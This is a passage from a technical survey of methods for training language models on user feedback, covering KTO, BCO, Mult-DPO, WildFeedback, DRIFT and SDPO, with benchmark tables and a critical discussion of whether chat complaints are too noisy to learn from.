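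The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average $\ell$ of the policy's own responses. Measuring it properly requires sampling new responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages $\ell$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched pairs because their responses are often unusually good or bad.

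Before training, $\ell$ and $z_0$ are zero and every response has a loss of 0.5. Suppose that later $z_0 = 4$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1:

| Response | $\ell$ | Input to the sigmoid | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Bad | −6 | 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

If the good response had reached only $\ell = 3$, the policy would be 20 times as likely as the reference model to generate it, but the response's value would be 0.475, lower than at the start, because typical responses would have gained more.

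Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point $z_0$ stops the policy from making crude changes. If the policy raises the probability of good responses by changing its style everywhere, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve. But training treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes gradients, so $z_0$ can't penalise a crude change directly and only affects how much each example contributes to the gradient.

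That push is strongest when $\ell$ is near $z_0$ and fades in both directions. If $\ell$ is 50 below $z_0$ for a response marked good, the push is less than 3% of its maximum. This protects the policy from wrong labels, but KTO may also learn little from a correct label on a response that is very unlikely under the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes over the data when this is a concern.

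### Unequal numbers of good and bad marks

For $n_D$ good responses and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ is between 1 and 1.5. The Amazon chatbot described earlier received 41 positive ratings and 229 negative ones, so with $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 5.6 and 8.4. They suggest a ratio below 1 for tasks where avoiding bad responses matters more, such as preventing toxic output.

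The weights also determine what happens when users disagree. If a share $q$ of users mark the same response good, the net push toward it is proportional to $\lambda_D q - \lambda_U(1-q)$. With equal weights, KTO makes a response more likely if more than half of its raters liked it. With $\lambda_D = 5.6$, the threshold falls to 15%, the overall share of positive ratings in the Amazon data, so a response counts as good if its ratings are better than average.

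Once the share of users who liked a response passes the threshold, KTO keeps raising the response's implicit reward until the sigmoid flattens, whether that share is 60% or 95%. Training the implicit reward with cross-entropy would preserve the proportion, so at 60% approval the reward would settle at $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the way KTO favors the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

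### KTO against DPO

The original experiments, from early 2024, split each preference pair into one good response and one bad one. Starting from a fine-tuned model derived from Mistral 7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured accuracy (%) on three benchmarks:

| Training | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 |
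| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 58.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log \sigma$ as its value function | 58.3 | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO kept most of its lead over DPO when trained on only one response from each pair, which halved the data. It lost most of that lead when $\log \sigma$, the function in the DPO loss, replaced the sigmoid. The sigmoid's fading gradient therefore seems to matter more than the reference point. KTO was also sensitive to its loss weights, and halving $\lambda_D$ lowered the reasoning score to 30.5.

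In other tests, GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the dataset's preferred ones. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO did about equally well on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better on the Llama models, partly because the models trained with DPO rambled and made up whole conversations.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on unbalanced data by randomly discarding up to 90% of the good responses and raising $\lambda_D$ to compensate. Llama 7B still did better with KTO on the reduced data than with DPO on the full dataset. DPO was a weak baseline, since the paper had earlier found that it added virtually nothing to fine-tuning at that size. Random deletion is also an easier test than real use, where the users who leave a thumbs-up may differ from those who don't.

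In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) also varied the balance of good and bad examples when they adapted KTO to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. Good examples helped more, which fits the advice to give good responses slightly more total weight. The trained model beat the original model in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, but they did not compare it with DPO.

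Evidence on noisy labels mostly favors KTO. *SeaPO* (2025) reports that on pairs in which both responses might be correct, DPO's results fluctuated slightly while KTO's improved modestly. When the bad responses contained deliberately added errors, DPO gained almost 4 points, and KTO did even better. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), DPO failed on pairs of software commands because the two responses were too similar, often differing in a single value. KTO doesn't subtract one response from the other, but if the data contains both, their opposite updates on the shared text will still largely cancel.

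The theoretical argument that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO has a gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's best policy can still make the minority's choice more likely. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so if B started out 100 times as likely as A, it ends up 1.7 times as likely. The theorem also shows that a KTO update moves the policy towards A. But DPO does too, so this doesn't prove that KTO would end up making A more likely than B.

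*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from live products, especially when one rating is much more common than the other, but it does not test that advice. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed KTO, expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preference pairs.

### When liked and disliked prompts differ

If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its liked responses will be about writing and most of its disliked ones about code. KTO's weights correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes, but not for this difference in subject. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed BCO, a method that corrects for the difference in subject, in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*.

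BCO treats the policy's implicit reward as the output of a classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For any pair, the cross-entropy of that classifier is larger than the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

With the implicit rewards from the DPO example, 0.139 and −0.069, the left side is 0.59 and the right side is 1.29. Training that drives the right side towards zero must also drive down the DPO loss. The right side has separate terms for liked and disliked responses, so the responses need not come from the same pair. BCO brings the two sides closer by subtracting a baseline from every implicit reward. This baseline is halfway between the average implicit rewards for liked and disliked responses.

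Averaging the two terms separately works only if the liked and disliked responses come from the same mix of prompts. BCO therefore trains a small classifier on the prompts alone and multiplies the loss for each disliked response by

$$\frac{P(\text{liked} \mid x)}{P(\text{disliked} \mid x)}$$

If 20% of prompts like this one come from the liked set, the weight is 0.25. If 80% do, it is 4. This weighting makes complaints about code count for less and the rarer complaints about writing count for more.

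Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs with three datasets, each containing one model's responses from UltraFeedback. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. KTO did not improve a 1.6-billion-parameter policy on two of the datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. On the third dataset, the policy trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. Adding only the baseline raised this to 13.8%, adding only the prompt weights raised it to 14.8%, and both together gave 16.2%.

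They also tested KTO on ordinary preference pairs, in which both responses answer the same prompt. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. But they used the same learning rate for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually needs a rate two to ten times as high as DPO's, so KTO may have been undertrained.

### Mult-DPO's clicked and unclicked sets

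A recommender system might record that a user clicked three films and ignored the others, but not which of the three the user preferred. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, built a loss for language models that recommend items. The prompt is the user's history or a conversation, and each response is the name of an item. The loss trains the model to rank every clicked item above every unclicked one, without imposing an order within either set.

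Give item $i$ the weight $w_i = e^{\hat r_i}$, where $\hat r_i$ is its implicit reward. The Plackett–Luce model assigns probabilities to complete rankings, so the exact probability of a set of $k$ clicked items is a sum over all their possible orders:

$$P_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{\text{orders}} \;\prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{w_t}{N + w_t + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of the item in place $t$, and $N$ is the total weight of the unclicked items, whose order does not matter. Ten clicked items have 3,628,800 possible orders. Another form of the sum needs $2^k$ terms for $k$ clicked items, or 1,024 for ten, but the number of terms still doubles with every extra click.

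Mult-DPO replaces the sum with a simpler event. Imagine drawing $k$ items at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights and putting each one back before the next draw. The *multinomial* probability of drawing every clicked item exactly once is

$$P_{\text{MN}} = k! \prod_{i \in \text{clicked}} \frac{w_i}{W}$$

where $W$ is the total weight of all the items. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss:

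$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}} = -\sum_{i \in \text{clicked}} \hat r_i + k \log \sum_{j \in \text{all}} e^{\hat r_j}$$

Suppose a user clicks films A and B, with weights 2 and 1, and ignores C and D, with weights of 1 each. The exact probability adds A then B, $\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.133$, to B then A, $\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{2}{4} = 0.100$, for a total of 0.233. The multinomial probability is $2 \times \frac{2}{5} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.160$. It can never exceed the exact value, because the multinomial also gives probability to draws that repeat an item. Before the constant is dropped, the multinomial loss is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss (here 1.83 and 1.46), and lowering it lowers that bound. For $k$ clicked items, the gap between the two losses is at most $(k-1)\log(1 + A/N)$, where $A$ and $N$ are the total weights of the clicked and unclicked items, so it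 shrinks when the unclicked items have more weight.

The shortcut's loss is lowest when all the clicked items have equal weight. If A's weight were 6 instead of 2, training would lower it even though the user clicked A, which training on the exact likelihood would never do.

Zhu and colleagues tested the loss on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with book, film and conversation data. The table gives NDCG for the top five recommendations, multiplied by 100:

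| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (BigRec) | 11.1 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| DPO, one pair at a time | 8.7 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| One clicked item against many others | 11.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| All clicked–unclicked pairs | 12.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Mult-DPO | 12.9 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

Mult-DPO's lead over training on all pairs is clear on Reddit but not on Goodreads, given standard errors of 0.2 to 0.35. On MovieLens, it only tied with imitating the clicked items. Its largest lead came on the dataset with the most positive items per prompt. When Zhu and colleagues used the full MovieLens ratings to form four ordered groups, a smaller model's score rose from 6.5 to 7.3.

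Mult-DPO can't learn from a single chatbot response with a thumbs-up, because it needs other candidates for the same prompt. It could suit an assistant that offers several short suggestions and records which ones the user takes. Scoring many film titles takes little compute because they share a long prompt and each title contains few tokens. Full-length answers would take much more.

### What an unmarked response counts as

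Most responses receive no mark at all, and the methods treat them very differently:

| Method | Treatment of an unmarked response | When this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal classifier | A negative example | Satisfied users often don't react |
| ImplicitRM | Disliked, or liked by a user with no reason to act, in estimated proportions | The estimates are wrong |
| KTO and BCO | Left out | Users who leave marks differ from those who don't |
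| Mult-DPO | Worse than every clicked item for the same prompt | The user never saw the item |

A heart classifier's label of 0 correctly records that the user left no heart. But a developer would be wrong to treat a low chance of a heart as a sign of a bad response. ImplicitRM, from Wang and colleagues, is designed to separate the chance of a heart from the quality of the response.

Leaving out unmarked responses avoids false negatives but discards most of the data. In the Amazon log, KTO would train on 270 answers and leave out the other 7,759. A developer could instead count unmarked responses as bad. But with one heart per thousand messages, the weighting rule would then set $\lambda_D$ to about 1,000 or more, so a single accidental heart would count as much as a thousand unmarked messages.

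Mult-DPO makes the strongest assumption, because it treats items without user feedback as negatives. For MovieLens, Zhu and colleagues used films with the top rating as positives and drew negatives at random from films the user had not rated, many of which the user may never have heard of. Random draws from a large catalogue rarely include a film the user would love. But Zhu and colleagues got better results on Goodreads by drawing items that the current policy scored highly, which are the unclicked items the user would most likely have enjoyed. A product that records which items it displayed could restrict the negatives to items the user had a chance to click.

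## How can a model learn from what the user writes next?

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked a response, and the user's next message often explains why. Someone who writes "No, I meant the second column" identifies both the mistake and the correction while just trying to get the job done. KTO and the signal classifiers reduce such a message to good or bad. Other methods are meant to use its content, but a developer first has to find the messages that contain feedback among millions that don't.

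### Finding feedback in conversation logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, divided this kind of feedback into five types. One of them then read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million chats with 25 different models, and counted each type:

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
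| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations contained at least one case. To search the whole log, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five definitions to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to copy out every passage of feedback and name its type. On the conversations they had labeled by hand, Mixtral flagged 134 passages. Of these, 58 were among the 101 real cases, so more than half of the flagged passages were wrong and 43 real cases were missed. Mixtral never labeled praise as a complaint. On the full log it extracted 173,859 examples. If it was as accurate there as on the hand-labeled conversations, about 75,000 of them were real.

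In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o assess each user message using criteria adapted from SPUR, the method for estimating satisfaction. GPT-4o labeled 27,711 messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. They compared its labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.50 for dissatisfaction, the more common and more useful signal. The human experts agreed with each other to a similar degree.

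Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely, even for the same log. GPT-4o found a signal in 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu and colleagues, in their study of user feedback in chat logs, read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Part of the difference arises because detectors miss much of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of it in conversations where Liu and colleagues had labeled every message. The rest of the difference comes from how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label the y-axis?" as feedback, though it may be a complaint about a missing label or just the next step in making a chart.

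### Labelling rules for coding agents

This ambiguity is worse with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf. Programmers often reply with a new instruction or a pasted error message and no comment on the work so far. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, wrote detailed rules for such cases and had a language model, Qwen-Plus, apply them to conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Each label describes what the user's message expresses about the agent's previous work:

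| User's message | Situation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on this data structure, add a created_at field" | The agent supplied the structure | Positive |
| "Add a 'remember me' feature" | The agent has just finished another feature | Neutral |
| "Change 'remember me' to auto-login" | The agent built what the user first asked for | Neutral |
| A pasted error message | The user ran the agent's code | Negative |
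| A pasted error message | The agent asked to see the error | Neutral |
| "The formatting is fine, but the sorting logic is wrong" | Any | Negative |

The labeling model must quote the words that justify each label and choose neutral when in doubt. It separately records whether the user's verdict was fair. If a user blames the agent for failing to read a file that another program has locked, the label is negative but the blame is unfair. If a user glances at a function that will never stop running and writes "Looks fine", the label is positive but the praise is undeserved, and the rules forbid using that code as a good example.

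Of 535,737 labeled rounds, excluding each conversation's opening request, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Qwen-Plus rated 98.9% of the users' verdicts as fair, but this isn't an independent check because the same model labeled the verdicts.

The Qwen Team then trained on these labels with a version of KTO that treats the agent's work between two user messages as one unit, or *span*. The reference point is a running average of the spans' implicit rewards, and the policy imitates the neutral spans. This model fixed 59.8% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the logged work regardless of label. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

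Leaving the rejected spans out of the imitation data lowered the average score on three bug-fixing benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving those spans 80% of the normal weight raised it to 44.4%. A rejected span may contain dozens of sensible steps and one bad one, so discarding the whole span loses useful examples.

### WildFeedback's preference pairs

DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and a complaint supplies only the worse one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the better one, in three steps:

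1. GPT-4o reads the user's feedback and summarises what the user wanted, such as "concise and direct answers".
2. The conversation up to the criticised response becomes the prompt, and the criticised response becomes the rejected one.
3. GPT-4o answers the prompt again with the summary as an instruction, and this answer becomes the preferred response.

This produced 20,281 pairs. Because some users want harmful things, GPT-4o was also told to keep its answer safe. In a second version of the dataset, the policy writes both responses but is given the summary only when writing the preferred one. In this version, the user's original complaint affects training only through the summary.

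Shi and colleagues trained three small models on each version, first by imitating the preferred responses and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, with new responses that GPT-4o ranked without any user feedback. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, in per cent:

| Model | Before | GPT-4o's responses: WildFeedback | GPT-4o's responses: UltraFeedback | Own responses: WildFeedback | Own responses: UltraFeedback |
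|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Models trained on WildFeedback did better than those trained on UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. UltraFeedback also produced most of the improvement over the starting models, so most of that improvement didn't depend on user feedback. The remaining lead could also come from WildChat's prompts, which are real conversations and much longer than UltraFeedback's.

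When GPT-4o compared the two responses in a pair without seeing the user's preferences, it often chose the one written without them, a problem that later became central to the argument about noise. When Shi and colleagues gave it the preferences as a checklist, it chose the preferred response over 70% of the time if GPT-4o had written it, but only about half the time if a smaller model had. They therefore discarded the smaller models' pairs in which GPT-4o chose the other response. GPT-4o thus detects the complaint, interprets it, and decides which of these pairs to keep, so a misreading at the first step affects all the later ones.

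### DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) keeps the response that displeased a real user as the rejected one and samples the preferred one from the current policy, instead of using GPT-4o's rewrites. The prompt contains the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to improve on the earlier response. *DRIFT* then trains the policy on these pairs with one pass of DPO and uses the updated policy to generate preferred responses for the next round.

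The rejected response comes from the logs, so it keeps its flaws as the policy improves. This is meant to solve a problem with self-generated pairs. When one policy writes both responses, they tend to become more alike as it improves. DPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other, so these effects cancel out on the text they share.

The method assumes that the new response is better than the old one, without using a scorer to check. This is plausible here because the logged responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, while the policies were newer Qwen2.5 models that had information about what had gone wrong. If the policy were weaker than the logged model, the response treated as better could be the worse one in many pairs.

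WildFeedback's labels supplied about 10,500 conversations with a dissatisfied user. In another 491, the user was dissatisfied and then satisfied after a revision, which gives a complete preference pair. All the methods in the table began with DPO on these 491 pairs. The numbers are scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from WildChat, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, after two rounds of training:

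| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| The 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| SPIN: satisfying response preferred, policy's own rejected | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.9 |
| Iterative DPO: policy writes both | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1 | 37.9 |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7 | 44.9 |

Iterative DPO is the most informative comparison with DRIFT because both methods get their preferred responses from the same kind of prompt. In iterative DPO, the policy writes the rejected responses without seeing the user's complaint. DRIFT instead uses responses that real users had complained about, which raised WildBench scores by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 6.9 for the larger.

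DRIFT did not beat the other methods on every measure, although Wang and colleagues report that it did. With about 4,000 examples, iterative DPO gave the 14-billion-parameter model a length-adjusted win rate of 47.3%, compared with 43.5% for DRIFT. The 491 complete pairs account for most of DRIFT's gain on AlpacaEval with the smaller model and all of it with the larger. The WildBench gains are more convincing, though the benchmark's questions come from the same log as the training data.

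SPIN's collapse shows why responses that satisfied users are poor examples to imitate. SPIN trains the policy to favor these responses over its own, but a response that pleased someone in 2023 may be worse than anything the current policy would write.

In a code editor, users often write a better version of the model's suggestion themselves. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, waits until the programmer moves on, and then takes the code that now sits between those two parts. Another language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and the policy learns to produce it. At Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

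### Self-distillation from the next message

WildFeedback and DRIFT treat the whole of a criticised response as bad. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which assigns blame to individual tokens and needs no second response. *Distillation* means training one model to match another's output probabilities. In SDPO, both are the same model, but one is given more information.

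Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the response and $o$ the user's next message. SDPO runs the model over the response twice. The first time, the model sees only $x$, as it would have when answering. The second time, the prompt also contains $o$, introduced as a future message from the user that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It only computes how likely each token of the existing response is in the two situations, and the log-ratio serves as that token's advantage:

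$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, o,\, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})}$$

Take the user quoted earlier who complained, "I said YES or NO only." The question was whether water is wet, and the response was "YES, water is wet." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
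| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The complaint leaves "YES" about as likely as before but makes the comma 25 times less likely, because a model that has read the complaint would stop after the first word. Training therefore lowers the probability of the comma. The lost probability goes to other tokens, including the one that ends the response, so the model learns to stop there even though nobody wrote out the correct answer. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is likely with or without the complaint, so training lowers the probability of those tokens very little. GRPO would instead give all the tokens the same advantage.

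On average, this update is the same as one that reduces the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of itself that has seen the next message:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid x,\, o,\, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar marks the frozen copy. The equivalence holds when the policy wrote the response itself. The main experiments used logged responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the equivalence is only approximate for their updates.

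The training data were 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with about 50,000 user follow-ups in all, at least one per conversation. The table shows four models before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. Arena-Hard v2 supplies the hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding, and the creative-writing prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
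|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The exception is Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval, but the same model fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts, while Qwen3-8B rose from 14.0 to 15.5. There are 500 hard prompts, so the fall is a difference of about six prompts and the rise is seven or eight, and either could easily be due to chance. The models consistently got modestly better at following instructions, with little loss in other skills.

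Imitation can't explain the improvement. Training Qwen3-4B to reproduce the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, whereas using the same responses as a record of mistakes helped somewhat.

SDPO uses the policy itself as the scorer instead of a reward model, but GPT-4o had selected the WildFeedback conversations used for training. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score still rose from 49.3 to 50.7, about half the earlier gain, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method can learn from unfiltered logs because an irrelevant follow-up barely changes the token probabilities. In one example, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 × 4 is, and every token in the email gets an advantage close to zero.

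A mistaken follow-up is more dangerous than an irrelevant one. If a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to give in, the second pass makes the correct answer less likely and training reinforces the error. According to the paper, SDPO can't tell benign signals from adversarial ones. SDPO also learns quickly. In a test with a simulated user who preferred concise, casual summaries, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 interactions. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. This speed is useful for a personal assistant but risky if many users share one model.

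### Is this feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues made the case for doubt in 2025. They took responses that had drawn complaints and asked GPT-4o-mini for new ones, either from the original request alone or with the old response and the complaint in view. Two older 7-billion-parameter models then learned to imitate 20,000 of the new responses. A further run applied KTO directly to original responses that users had liked or disliked. These are the results for data from WildChat:

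| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on liked and disliked responses | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New responses after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

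Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has short questions. On WildBench, which has long and detailed ones, showing the complaint gave clearly worse results than hiding it, and Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to meet unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely.

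They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new response directly, this time on the LMSYS log. The response written with the complaint won 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% of the time, or about even, when it was also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied in September 2026 that the fault lay with the judges. Their experiment began with errors they had planted themselves. They took answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model add one of four kinds of mistake, such as reversing a cause and its effect or deleting an essential step. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers, with or without a short simulated complaint. They repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints from public chat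 logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem:

| Reviser | Planted errors, without feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, without feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 26% | 53% |

Merely saying that something was wrong also helped, though much less than giving a correction. It raised the rate of fixed errors by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

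The same Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions side by side, without seeing the feedback. On the real complaints, it preferred the large model's revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at the 215 cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. The judge still preferred the revision that had not fixed it in 62.8% of them. For the small model, it preferred the one that had fixed the problem, but in only 54% of cases.

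They offer two reasons. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style, such as tone and formatting, and the judge seems to reward polish. Models also have trouble recognising errors they can't correct alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions of planted errors, it picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error without the feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't. If the second reason is right, AI judges undervalue user feedback that they couldn't have worked out themselves.

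### How far the reply goes

The planted errors provide strong evidence because the complaints about them are known to be right. The evidence from real users is weaker. The judge reads each complaint and checks whether the revision does what the user asked, so a model that has read the complaint has an advantage whether or not the user was right. If a user wrongly says that a date is false, a revision that changes the date would pass.

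The judge also agreed poorly with a human on real complaints. Kappa was only 0.24 on a sample of 63 real cases, not far above chance, compared with 0.81 on planted errors. Random mistakes would mostly make the difference between the two kinds of revision harder to see, but the judge may favour revisions that repeat the complaint's wording, which would exaggerate the difference. The 215 cases depend on the same decisions, and in some of them the "unfixed" answer was probably fine, so preferring it was not a mistake. The judge chose the unfixed answer 62.8% of the time, but this figure may therefore overstate its failures.

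Don-Yehiya and colleagues also filtered the real complaints, because many users object to something that only they would mind. In the paper's example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Training on that complaint could teach a model to give everyone vegan recipes. Gemini 3 Flash kept only the feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of the complaints, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of its decisions. The results therefore don't cover the other half of the complaints, which WildFeedback and SDPO do not remove. The filter also adds another learned model's judgement between the user and the policy.

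Finally, the experiment tested revision, not training. A model that can repair an answer after reading a complaint won't necessarily answer new questions better after training on such repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but Liu and colleagues' losses on WildBench are hard to explain by judges overlooking fixes, because those questions came with no complaints to fix. Judges' preference for polished answers could still account for part of the loss.

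DRIFT raised scores on the same benchmark, although its preferred responses also came from a model that had seen the complaint. Unlike Liu and colleagues' training, it kept the criticised response in the loss and used the policy's own text as the better one. Its models were also newer. The contrast with the criticised response most likely explains the better result, since replacing that response with the policy's own text lowered iterative DPO's scores by five to seven points. SDPO, which also learns from what was wrong with the old response instead of imitating a new one, avoided large drops in score as well. This evidence suggests that complaints are more useful for showing a model what to avoid than for producing new answers to copy.

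## What happened when live products were trained on user signals?

Researchers tested most of the methods above on benchmarks or with simulated users. Meta, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have trained models on signals from their own products and published some of the results. The signal usually went up, but it is harder to tell whether the answers got better, and in several cases they got worse in ways the signal didn't capture.

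### BlenderBot's conversations

The oldest of these cases used data from a live product but did not include a live test. BlenderBot was a Meta research chatbot with about 3 billion parameters that anyone could talk to online. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* used 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023, along with the users' replies. It trained a small classifier for each of several signals to predict whether a message would produce that signal. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies to each test conversation, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n sampling, left the chatbot itself unchanged.

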